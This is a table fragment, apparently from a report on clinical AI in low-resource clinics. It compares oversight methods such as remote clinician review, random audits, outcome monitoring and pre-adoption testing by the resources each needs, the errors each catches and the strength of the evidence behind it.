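| Remote clinician reviews every case later | Enough to examine and describe the patient | Regular, but it can be slow | Misdiagnoses that show in the notes; missing drugs or staff only if somebody lists them | Weak: a simulation with actors and a small study in Boston |
| Software passes on uncertain cases | Enough to operate the tool | Whenever it refers a case | Only those where the software is unsure | Weak: such systems exist, but confidence may mislead with unfamiliar patients |
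| Human review on appeal | Enough to doubt a result | Whenever somebody appeals | False alarms, refusals and obviously unsuitable advice; rarely a false all-clear | Very weak: mostly argument |
| Random audits | Enough to keep usable records | Occasional | Common misdiagnoses, including confident ones | Weak: sound statistics, but little testing in poor clinics |
| Outcome monitoring | Enough to trace patients | Telephone or home visits | Missed disease and treatments that are unsafe locally, given enough patients | Weak: many patients are hard to reach |
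| Limited task for the health worker | Training for that task | None | Missing drugs or equipment, and patients who are visibly sicker than the software suggests | Weak: indirect support from Kano |
| Testing with the least-trained user before adoption | The clinic's ordinary staff | Only what the tool itself needs | Poor images, missing information and misunderstood results, in clinics like those tested | Moderate for narrow tools such as retinal screening; weak for general LLMs |
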